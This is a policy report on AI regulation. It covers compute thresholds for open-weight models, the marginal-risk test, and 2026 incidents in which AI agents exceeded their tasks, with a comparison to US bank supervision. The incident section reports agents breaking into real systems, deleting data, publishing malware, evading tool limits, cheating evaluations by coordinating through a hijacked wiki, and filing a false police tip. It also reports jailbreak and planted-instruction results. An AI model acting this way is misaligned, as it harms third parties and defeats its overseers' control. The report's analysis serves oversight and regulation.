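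The EU's threshold therefore probably covers the best open-weight models but not the next tier. The American thresholds cover neither. K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's and New York's laws.

Benchmarks may also make these models look stronger than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by roughly 4–6 months on tests with public questions but 8–10 months on private ones. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, whether or not the developer intends it, so the gap on private tests is probably the better guide to how a model handles an unfamiliar task.

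### Why capability can outrun training compute

This is partly because developers get better at training. DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash's base model is comparable to V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding, though it came a few months later and used less than half the compute. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that raising a threshold to spare startups therefore exempts increasingly capable models.

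*Distillation* is another reason a capable model can fall below the threshold. A developer has a large model write answers and trains a smaller model to imitate them. DeepSeek did this with R1 and released several small models that reasoned much better than they had before distillation. A distilled model benefits from the compute used to train the larger one, but under the Commission's guidelines that compute doesn't count towards the smaller model's total.

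Developers also reuse models more directly. They can start from existing weights, as DeepSeek did when it built R1 on V3, or add parameters to a trained model and continue training it. This is ordinary engineering, usually done to save the cost of repeating training rather than because of regulation.

The fourth reason is inference compute, which is the hardest to account for with a threshold because it leaves the model unchanged. A reasoning model that writes ten pages of working before it answers a mathematics question will usually do better than one that answers immediately. It can also try a problem many times. R1-Zero's score in the mathematics competition rose from 77.9% to 86.7% when its developers took the most common of 16 answers instead of a single one.

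### Ord's argument and its limits

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this could break regulation by training compute altogether. Research on the trade-off suggests that ten times as much inference often improves performance as much as three to ten times as much training. Ord's rule of thumb is

$$\log_{10} C_{\text{effective}} = \log_{10} C_{\text{training}} + 0.7 \log_{10} m,$$

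where *C* is compute and *m* is the factor by which someone increases inference. If a model took 10²⁴ operations to train and its user multiplies inference by 10,000, the result is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. Ord rounds this to 10²⁷, so a model at a tenth of the EU's threshold would perform like one at a hundred times the threshold.

That is an extreme case, and Ord gives reasons why few models would reach it. Many methods stop helping beyond a certain point, however much the user spends, and going further takes research. The gains are largest for problems that take people a long time or have answers a computer can verify, such as programming, and small for tasks that depend on intuition. Someone also has to pay for the extra computation each time. If every task takes a hundred times the computation, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, which makes it harder for criminals to use an open-weight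 model on a large scale. This limit matters less to an attacker who needs to solve one valuable problem.

Ord was also writing when reports suggested that developers were gaining little from larger training runs. If they had stopped scaling up, regulators could have learned very little about new models from their training compute. But Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 suggest that at least one company kept scaling up. When developers use inference to produce training data, that computation generally counts towards the EU's threshold. The problem Ord identifies is mainly with the computation users pay for after release.

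In *Beyond Training*, the computer scientist Samar Ansari compares the EU's presumption, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary arrangements, and finds that none of them attaches a duty to inference. The developer of a model above the EU's threshold must still manage the risks of heavy use, but no amount of inference triggers these duties for a model below it.

Ansari also examined twenty ways to monitor or control inference. Some commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but they mostly depend on a cloud company running the model. They are therefore poorly suited to V3 or K2.5, which people can run on their own machines.

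### Adjusting how the law counts compute

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommends keeping the thresholds but changing how compute is counted, with a correction for each of four techniques.

| Technique | Recommended correction |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count it in the US once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
| Reusing a model, including distillation | Assume a saving of up to tenfold |
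| Expanding a trained model | Assume a saving of 20–76% |
| Heavy inference | Count it, with a larger allowance for mathematics and coding |

The rule for fine-tuning is sensible and easy to apply, and the EU and California already count later training.

The correction for reuse is riskier. If regulators applied the full tenfold factor, a distilled model that took 2 × 10²⁴ operations would count as 2 × 10²⁵ and fall under the EU's presumption, even if it had learned only polite customer service from the larger model. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure these savings. A correction that large should prompt a closer look at the model rather than trigger the full set of duties.

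Inference is the hardest to correct for. Before release, a developer doesn't know how much computation its customers will use, and the developer of an open-weight model may never find out. The same weights could also be above the threshold for one user and below it for another. As Ord says, thresholds regulate dangerous objects, and counting inference would make them depend on use. He suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to benefit from heavy inference. Developers wouldn't need to predict customers' behaviour, but by 2026 this threshold would cover most serious language models, since reasoning has become a standard feature.

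### The marginal-risk test

All of this shows that a developer can make a capable model with relatively little compute, but not that the model is dangerous enough to count as a false negative. V3 could have matched the best models at school mathematics without helping a criminal do anything new.

The *marginal-risk test* deals with this more directly. It covers the harm an open-weight model makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models, after accounting for defences. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a version of it in a 2024 paper on open models. An assessor specifies the threat, establishes how large it is without the model and how well current defences work, and looks for evidence of additional risk. The assessor then considers how easily society could defend itself against that added risk, and states the uncertainties.

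Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of getting working malware past a company's defences with existing tools, and a 2.5% chance with a new model. The marginal risk is half a percentage point, however alarming the model's instructions look on their own. If the company can update its software within a week, the lasting increase in risk may be close to zero.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used this approach in a July 2024 report, which the 2023 executive order had requested. The agency compared open-weight models with closed models and other existing technology, and weighed the risks of open weights against their benefits for research and competition. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting the weights of current models or to rule out restrictions on future ones. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and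 be ready to act.

That was a reasonable conclusion in 2024, but the test has a weakness when releases come every few weeks. If each new model makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the previous one, no single release looks serious, yet after ten releases the attack is 2.6 times as likely to succeed. Assessors should also compare each model with a fixed starting point, such as the tools available in 2023.

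### Whether DeepSeek's models were false negatives

By this test V3 probably added little. Meta had published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B five months earlier, and V3 was better at mathematics and programming but not obviously better at anything a terrorist needed. There is a stronger case that R1 added something, since it made public a level of reasoning that had been available mainly through OpenAI's service.

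Later evaluations found that R1 had weak safeguards. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on it in January 2025, and it blocked none. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that a newer version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on the newer version were about twelve times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions that testers had planted in their tasks.

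These results are less damning than they seem, at least for catastrophic misuse. CAISI measured whether the model complied, not whether its answers would have helped anyone do serious harm. It also found DeepSeek's best model well behind the best American ones, especially at software engineering and cyber tasks. A determined attacker can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, so good refusals at release would have given limited protection. In Cisco's test, Llama 3.1 405B, which was far above the EU's threshold, did almost as badly as R1.

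The finding about agents is a more practical concern. If a company lets a DeepSeek agent read its email, an outsider could take control of the agent by sending a message. That risk depends on what access the company gives the agent, so rules about use would handle it better than any compute threshold.

The closest thing to evidence of serious marginal risk came in October 2026, when Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* reported that the open-weight GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. Skilled people could already do this, but there are few of them, and many more people can download a model. The defence is to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them. GLM 5.3 may be above the EU's threshold, so this is evidence of what open-weight models can do, but not necessarily of what the threshold misses.

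V3 was arguably a false negative by the Act's own definition, because it roughly matched the most advanced models of its time on several tests. Nobody has shown that it was a false negative in terms of harm. That offers some reassurance about V3 but little about its successors, because DeepSeek published the weights before outsiders could test them and can't withdraw them.

### What each repair would get wrong

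In 2025 a Commission spokesperson told Out-Law that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold (*EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*). The spokesperson also said that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it.

Lowering the threshold to 2 × 10²⁴ would cover V3, K2.5 and V4-Flash. But at the 2024 prices Heim and Koessler used, that much computation costs about $1.4 million, less than the $2.5 million a year assumed earlier for complying with the EU's duties. The lower threshold would also cover models that are not generally considered frontier models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, for example, took more compute to train than DeepSeek-V3.2 and scores almost six points lower on Epoch AI's index. And if training keeps getting more efficient, the next V4-Flash could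 be below the new threshold within a year or two. Some experts would raise the threshold instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to set the EU's at 10²⁶ and review it periodically, which would exempt V4-Pro and probably K3.

Capability evaluations would identify efficient models regardless of their compute, and would exempt large, mediocre ones. But public benchmarks would also flag models that score well only because their training data included the questions, and a developer could still train a dangerous model to score badly.

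Counting users works best for harms that grow with reach, such as bad medical advice from a popular chatbot. DeepSeek's own app would have reached a user threshold quickly. But counting users works poorly for misuse, because it flags a harmless app with 50 million users and misses a model that six criminals have downloaded.

Regulators who designate models individually should make the fewest errors per decision, because they can consider capability, users and safeguards together. Out-Law thought DeepSeek a likely candidate for designation in the EU. But the duties begin only after officials decide, which is too late to prevent a bad release of an open-weight model. The AI Office would also miss some models because its team is small. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so the office would face suspicion that it was choosing by nationality.

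A modest addition would fix more than any of these alone. Lawmakers could require developers to notify the regulator, and test for a few catastrophic abilities, before publishing the weights of any model that scores close to the frontier on a broad set of private benchmarks. Compute would still trigger the early duties, such as protecting weights during training. Many of the models covered by this rule would be harmless, and their developers would lose some money and perhaps a few weeks. A dishonest developer could still hide a strong model's scores, but would have trouble keeping them secret after release, because companies like Artificial Analysis test every prominent model within days.

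## AI agents that acted outside their assigned tasks in 2026

Laws that list risky uses and regulators that assess each use both depend on people being able to foresee a system's harms from its purpose. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) defines AI *agents* as AI systems that accomplish tasks by autonomously interacting with the world. Their harms are harder to foresee from their purpose because they choose many of their own steps. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a series of cases in which agents did things nobody had asked them to do, mostly with minor effects. Most of the agents were in training or tests at the time, so the cases also raise the question of whether the law covers models that a company uses only in-house.

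### The Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent had just failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

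The agent retrieved public and non-public data, including parts of the portal's program files and settings. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to an earlier Information Age article, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His government plans an AI safety law for 2027.

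OpenAI's security team had noted the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia's inbox for public tip-offs, and staff found the message the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. A 72-hour reporting deadline like New York's would have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but it would not have helped OpenAI discover the breach sooner.

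OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

An assessment of the intended use would almost certainly have missed the risk of a break-in. Research on medical spending is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, and an official who examined the project individually would have worried about wrong figures instead. The model was part of the cause, since the task did not call for breaking in when ordinary access failed. Supervision also failed, because nobody stopped the agent or noticed the break-in for weeks.

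### OpenAI's other published cases

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. The best known is the July attack on Hugging Face, in which, Stan reports, the agents were trying to cheat on an evaluation. They also got into a user's account at another service and the systems of a customer of the cloud-computing company Modal Labs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

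That is strong evidence of poor supervision. But the models also broke out of a test environment that OpenAI meant to be secure, so better supervision would have had to contain models that were actively getting around it.

Outside researchers uncovered another case, in which OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits since mid-May to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents used it as a message board for tips on cheating in OpenAI's evaluations. Reuters reported that OpenAI had known for weeks and kept quiet. The company replied that the industry has no clear standard for disclosing such incidents. Even if that is true, OpenAI didn't need a standard to tell the owner of the hijacked website.

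### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth in September in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. In each evaluation, the model's task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but it did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

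The consequences were more serious than in Australia. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with a similar name, downloaded the company's user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped once it concluded that they were real. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

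Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but changed its view after a longer investigation. Its researchers reran the Mythos 5 incident from various points, changing how clear it was that the target might be real. The model carried on when the evidence was clearer and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. In a simulated version of a misconfigured test, which the researchers also built, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This difference suggests that the faulty environment was not the whole explanation, since all three models were tested in it.

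Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. Both causes were therefore necessary, and a company can fix the environment much faster than it can retrain a model.

Assessing how the model would be used should have caught these four cases, because anyone reviewing a plan to have a model attack computers without its usual safeguards would ask whether it could reach real ones. Tests of Mythos 5 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) show that such an assessment is not always enough. AISI deliberately allowed internet access, which was then its standard practice. Its specialists knew exactly what the model was for but misjudged how it would behave. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions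 that affected real people and organisations.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reports that Claude exploited a software flaw on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data, and evaded limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents.

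On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police objected that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that they also complained of hearing nothing for months. The tip was marked as spam and does not seem to have diverted police resources, according to *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (Bonifacic, 2026). A more believable tip could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

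"Generating example tasks" sounds harmless, so an assessment of the declared use alone would have missed the danger. Asking what the agent could do would probably have revealed it, because an agent that can submit real forms on random websites will sooner or later find one with serious consequences. The main fault was giving the model that ability without supervision. The model was also partly at fault, since a sensible person with the same instructions would have left the police form alone.

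### Whether scale predicts this behaviour

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 places the model in the company's "small, fast model class". Anthropic has not published the model's training compute, so nobody outside the company can say whether it exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If Anthropic trained the model on 20 trillion tokens, for example, it would need about 83 billion active parameters to reach the threshold.

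The table summarises how each approach would have dealt with the incidents. Neither company has published the relevant compute figures, so "probably" in the table marks a guess based on estimates for their earlier models.

| Incident | Would the declared use have revealed the risk? | Model above the EU threshold? | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | No | Probably | Model, supervision |
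| Hugging Face | Partly, since OpenAI tried to isolate the models | Probably | Model, supervision |
| DseWiki | No | Unknown | Model, supervision |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Yes | Probably | Model, internet access, supervision |
| AISI's tests | Yes | Probably | Model, internet access |
| Philadelphia tip | Only if the assessor considered its tools | Unknown | Form access, supervision |

A small model can overstep its task, as Haiku did when it filled in a form, so scale is a poor guide to whether an agent will misbehave. It may be a better guide to how much damage follows, since the most harmful break-ins involved some of the strongest models of their time. This is weak evidence, though, because developers run their strongest models through the most dangerous tests.

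Tests before release might not have helped even where a scale presumption covered the model. Haiku 4.5 got a perfect score on Anthropic's agentic misalignment test, which grew out of earlier models' blackmail threats, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. A test for blackmail gives little information about whether a model will carelessly submit a form. Anthropic's pre-release audit also did not reveal how Mythos 5 would behave. IT Brief New Zealand reports that a limited, monitored internal rollout of an OpenAI model built for long tasks revealed behaviour that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI halted access and added tests based on that behaviour.

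Ongoing duties, such as monitoring agents while they run and reporting incidents, would therefore have been the most useful in these cases. A rule that applied to the company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, would have covered Haiku regardless of its compute.

### Models that companies use only in-house

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines *internal deployment* as making a model available only within the company that developed it. Andrš notes that an internal-only model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. The Medicare model was also internal.

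The European Commission considers an in-house model to be on the EU market if its use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. A model that writes much of the code for a company's commercial products could well meet the first condition, though a model the company is still training probably couldn't.

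*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines four ways to read the Act as covering internal deployment, along with the objections to them. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose. That definition fits a planned pilot better than an unplanned break-in by an agent on the internet, even though the agent is operating in real-world conditions.

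Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that the Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run, and a provider's duties to apply throughout. The duties could therefore cover the period in which the breach happened if OpenAI eventually sold the Medicare model in the EU, but probably wouldn't if it never did. That is a poor way to decide whether the duties apply, since the breach did the same damage either way.

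American rules have dealt with this more directly. The 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report ongoing and planned training. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. However, none of the 2026 incidents caused harm close to the scale that SB 53 counts as catastrophic.

### Risk in the model or risk in its access

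People who favour rules on models can argue that these incidents show a risk that stays with the model across tasks, since similar behaviour appeared in medical research, hacking exercises and work on random webpages. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. No list of uses could anticipate all of this behaviour, and a developer can reduce it in every use by training the model better.

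The opposing view is that most of the harm was minor and came from giving agents too much access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stresses that one partner built all four of the faulty Anthropic evaluations. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), attributes incidents with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to a misconfigured environment. OpenAI says its incidents in outside evaluations happened under reduced safeguards that do not reflect ordinary deployment. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. These accounts fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety is not a property of a model.

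It is hard to say how common the behaviour is, because the number of runs in which agents could have misbehaved is mostly unknown. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, and a search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as bad, which works out at one run in about 69 million. But most of those agents never had a chance to attack anything. In AISI's tests, where every run had internet access, the rate was 9 in 43, or about one in five. METR's 44 cases and OpenAI's 19 can't be converted to rates, because nobody outside the companies knows how many similar runs passed without incident. The incident counts may also be too low, since Anthropic's first search missed one and outsiders exposed the DseWiki case.

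Observed harm is also an unreliable guide because a mild outcome may be luck. When Anthropic reran the case of the research model that stopped its attack, the model kept attacking in most of the reruns.

Rules on access would probably prevent more of the harms seen so far than rules based on scale, and at lower cost. They could require developers to isolate risky tests, monitor agents in real time and block them from submitting forms on real websites. They would cover both Haiku and Mythos, and no one would have to calculate training compute. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has already cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic has also deployed a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test. However, tests without the internet are less realistic, so they may reveal less about how a model will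 behave after release.

Access rules become less reliable as models get better at breaking through barriers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that its recent pre-release models never broke out of its test environments to reach outside systems that were off limits. OpenAI's models did break out of theirs. A developer needs stronger isolation for a model that can break out than for Haiku, and would have to test a model's hacking ability during training to know whether it can.

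## Bank supervision: size thresholds and case-by-case designation

AI regulators have only a few years of incidents to learn from, but American financial regulators have used both approaches since 2010. Banks face stricter supervision once they reach a certain size, while a council of regulators assesses insurers and other financial companies one at a time. Bommasani and colleagues want governments to be able to adjust AI thresholds over time, but such adjustments can go wrong. Congress raised the bank threshold fivefold in 2018, and a bank that had benefited from the change failed in 2023.

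### The $50 billion threshold

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 in response to the 2008 financial crisis, when trouble at a few large companies spread through the financial system. The Act put every bank holding company (a company that owns one or more banks) with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. These companies had to meet tougher requirements for capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and for liquidity, the cash and easily sold assets that cover withdrawals. They also had to undergo stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined recession, and write plans for how they could be wound down in an orderly way if they failed.

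A bank above the threshold could not become exempt by showing that its business was safe, although the Fed could adjust the standards to a bank's size and riskiness. Regional banks complained that the threshold treated them like Wall Street banks. A bank with $50 billion of local mortgages and business loans was in the same legal class as JPMorgan Chase, which was about fifty times as large and traded derivatives around the world. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the Act is named after, later agreed that $50 billion was too low.

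The best-known figures on compliance costs come from much smaller banks. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found in 2016 that compliance made up 8.7% of non-interest expenses at banks with less than $100 million in assets, compared with 2.9% at banks with $1–10 billion. This suggests that much of the cost is fixed, so a regional bank with $60 billion could probably bear it more easily than a small-town lender. But stress tests and failure plans were extra duties, and some banks evidently thought them worth avoiding. New York Community Bancorp had about $49 billion in assets at the end of both 2016 and 2017, and passed $50 billion only in 2018, the year Congress raised the threshold.

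The 2018 law set the automatic threshold at $250 billion, which cut the number of banks it covered from about 38 to 12. The law released most banks below $100 billion from the stricter standards and let the Fed decide which standards to apply to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. The following year the Fed sorted large banks into four categories. A bank's size determined its category unless other measures of complexity put it in a higher one (Congressional Research Service, 2023). Critics of compute thresholds often recommend something similar for AI.

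### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits mainly from technology startups and their investors. Its parent company's assets grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, and the bank put much of the new money into long-term bonds that paid little interest. When the Fed raised interest rates in 2022, those bonds lost value. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year, for example, is worth about 80% of its face value once new bonds pay 4%. By the end of 2022 the company had about $15 billion of losses on bonds it planned to hold until they matured. Accounting rules let it leave these losses out of its capital, which was about $16 billion.

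On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money before others did. They withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and asked for about $100 billion more on the morning of 10 March, when regulators closed the bank. The bank had about $209 billion in assets, which was below the automatic threshold. The government guaranteed all its deposits because officials feared runs on other banks, and the FDIC, which insures deposits, first estimated its loss at $20 billion.

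The following month the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own conduct, which gives four causes. SVB's directors and managers failed to manage its risks. Supervisors did not appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and they did too little to make it fix the problems they found. Looser rules after 2018 and a less assertive supervisory policy made these problems worse.

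The rules were looser, and the law firm Arnold & Porter (2023) notes that they also lagged behind SVB's growth. Under the Federal Reserve timetable, the liquidity tests for SVB's category began to apply in the third quarter of 2022, and SVB's first Fed-run stress test was due in 2024, a year after the bank failed.

The Fed also worked out what would have applied without the 2018 law and the changes that followed. SVB would have fallen about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023, so it would have had to act before the run began. But that requirement prepares a bank for 30 days of heavy withdrawals, and SVB's customers tried to take out more than 80% of its deposits within two days. Under the older capital rules, SVB would have had to count losses on the bonds it was prepared to sell, but not the much larger losses on those it planned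 to keep. *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (regreport.info, 2023) quotes the review's conclusion that higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

Others give the looser rules even less of the blame. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* agrees that managers and supervisors failed, but names inflation and the Fed's own rate rises as the third factor instead of the 2018 law. Michael Barr, who led the review, favoured stricter rules and had taken up his post only in 2022, so he had some reason to blame his predecessors' policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* reports the argument that ordinary supervision, which applies to every bank, was more likely to catch SVB's problems than the size-based rules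 were. The stress tests support this argument, because the Fed's severe scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates would stay low, and a bank mainly at risk from rising rates could have passed it comfortably.

When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 unresolved findings from its examiners. Individual assessment had identified many of the bank's faults, but nobody forced the bank to correct them in time.

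The 2018 changes affected both the threshold and supervision, so a failure of supervision does not show that the threshold hardly mattered. Fed policymakers at the time wanted to reduce the burden on banks, and their aims included "increasing the burden of proof on supervisors", according to the review (quoted in DLA Piper, 2023). An examiner who needs more evidence before ordering a bank to fix something will usually take longer to order it.

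Restoring the $50 billion threshold would not have covered every bank that failed that spring, because the stricter standards applied to holding companies and neither Signature Bank nor First Republic had one.

If the stricter rules cost each of the 26 banks released in 2018 an extra $50 million a year, which is a guess, the total would be $1.3 billion a year. The old threshold would justify that cost if it prevented roughly one $20 billion loss every fifteen years. But if the rules would stop only one such failure in four, as the Fed's cautious conclusion might suggest, they would pay for themselves only if failures of that size threatened about every four years.

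### What the council assumed about MetLife

Dodd-Frank has no automatic size threshold for insurers, fund managers and other companies that aren't banks. It created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the heads of the financial regulators under the Treasury secretary, and let it designate individual companies for supervision by the Fed. The council started with a numerical screen for size, debt and similar measures, studied the companies that exceeded it, and then examined a few in depth. This is close to the combined design in the invented market of 200 AI models, where an easily obtained measure of scale determines which models are assessed.

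According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), the council designated four companies in 2013 and 2014: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and General Electric's lending business. MetLife's case took 17 months. The company met the council's staff 12 times and submitted more than 21,000 pages before the vote. In December 2014, the council voted 9–1 to designate MetLife, which then sued.

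The Act let the council designate a company if "material financial distress" at the company could threaten the country's financial stability. The council assumed the distress and considered only its effects. In March 2016, federal judge Rosemary Collyer cancelled MetLife's designation for three reasons (*MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, 2016).

The council's 2012 guidance divided the analysis into six categories. Size, interconnectedness and the difficulty of replacing a company's services would show how much damage its distress could do. Debt, liquidity and existing regulation would show how vulnerable it was to distress. But with MetLife, the council used all six to judge the damage. Collyer ruled that the council had committed itself to estimating the likelihood of distress, and that an agency that changes its policy has to admit the change and explain it. She did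 not rule that the Act itself required such an estimate.

The council also predicted severe damage without calculating how much. It said that investors holding $30.6 billion of one type of MetLife-backed security "could sustain losses", but not how large the losses might be. It refused to subtract $48.7 billion for collateral, the assets that creditors could keep if MetLife didn't pay.

Finally, the council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a Supreme Court decision from the previous year, which held that an agency can't call a regulation appropriate while ignoring its cost. MetLife had argued that billions of dollars in new costs could make it more likely to fail, and the council never answered that argument. The council would have struggled to estimate the cost, though, because the Fed had not yet written the standards that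 designated insurers would have to meet.

### Whether likelihood should count

The Financial Stability Oversight Council appealed, arguing in its *Brief for Appellant* (2016) that the Act allows for the inherent uncertainty of financial crises and that the guidance never committed the council to estimating the likelihood of distress. The Constitutional Accountability Center (2017) also defended the council for asking what MetLife's distress would do rather than how likely it was.

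AIG's collapse gives this position some support. The company had a credit rating in the AA range until the day before the government rescued it in September 2008, so an honest assessor a year earlier would have put its chance of failure close to zero. Small differences in such an estimate can also determine whether designation is worthwhile. Suppose a company's failure would cost the economy $500 billion, and designation would prevent it at a cost of $1 billion a year. If the chance of failure is 1 in 5,000 a year, the expected loss is $100 million a year and designation isn't worth its cost, but if the chance is 1 in 200, the expected loss is $2.5 billion a year and designation is well worth it. Nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart for a company that has never come close to failing.

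But a test that leaves out the likelihood of collapse will mostly pick out large insurers, because almost any very large insurer would do damage if it collapsed. The council's defenders underrate this consequence. The council had in effect applied a presumption from scale, yet its decision ran to 341 pages, according to the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Reply Brief for Appellant* (2016). The Act separately offers a more direct route, allowing designation when a company's size, scale or interconnectedness could itself threaten stability. Collyer observed that the council's reasoning would have suited that standard, but the council had not relied on it.

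No appeals court settled the question. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports that the council gave up its court fight to designate MetLife in 2018, under a new administration. The council itself had withdrawn the other three designations by the end of that year. It withdrew the one for General Electric's lending business in 2016, after the company had sold more than half its assets, so designation probably led at least one company to become less dangerous.

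### Guidance that changes with the administration

Since then the council has revised its guidance each time the White House changed parties. Sullivan & Cromwell compare the versions, which differ mainly on the points MetLife raised.

| Guidance | Where the council starts | Must it assess the likelihood of distress? | Must it weigh costs and benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Individual companies | Disputed until the MetLife ruling | No |
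| 2019 | Risky activities across the market | Yes | Yes |
| 2023 | Either | No | No |
| 2026 proposal | Risky activities across the market | Yes | Yes, including effects on economic growth |

The council's approach of starting with activities resembles the EU's list of high-risk uses. The council looks for a practice that could spread losses, such as heavy short-term borrowing, and asks the relevant regulator to deal with it at every company. It considers designating a company only if that doesn't work. This avoids burdening one insurer while its competitors sell the same product without the extra rules, which was a common complaint about the 2012 approach. It works less well when the danger comes from how one company combines many activities, as it did at AIG, or when the regulator won't act, which it is free to do because the council's recommendations aren't binding.

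The 2026 proposal also adds what Sullivan & Cromwell call an "off-ramp". After a preliminary review, the council would tell the company or its regulators what to fix and expect them to deal with material risks within 180 days. If they did, the company would avoid designation. This is sensible because it could achieve the same result as at General Electric without three years of supervision first.

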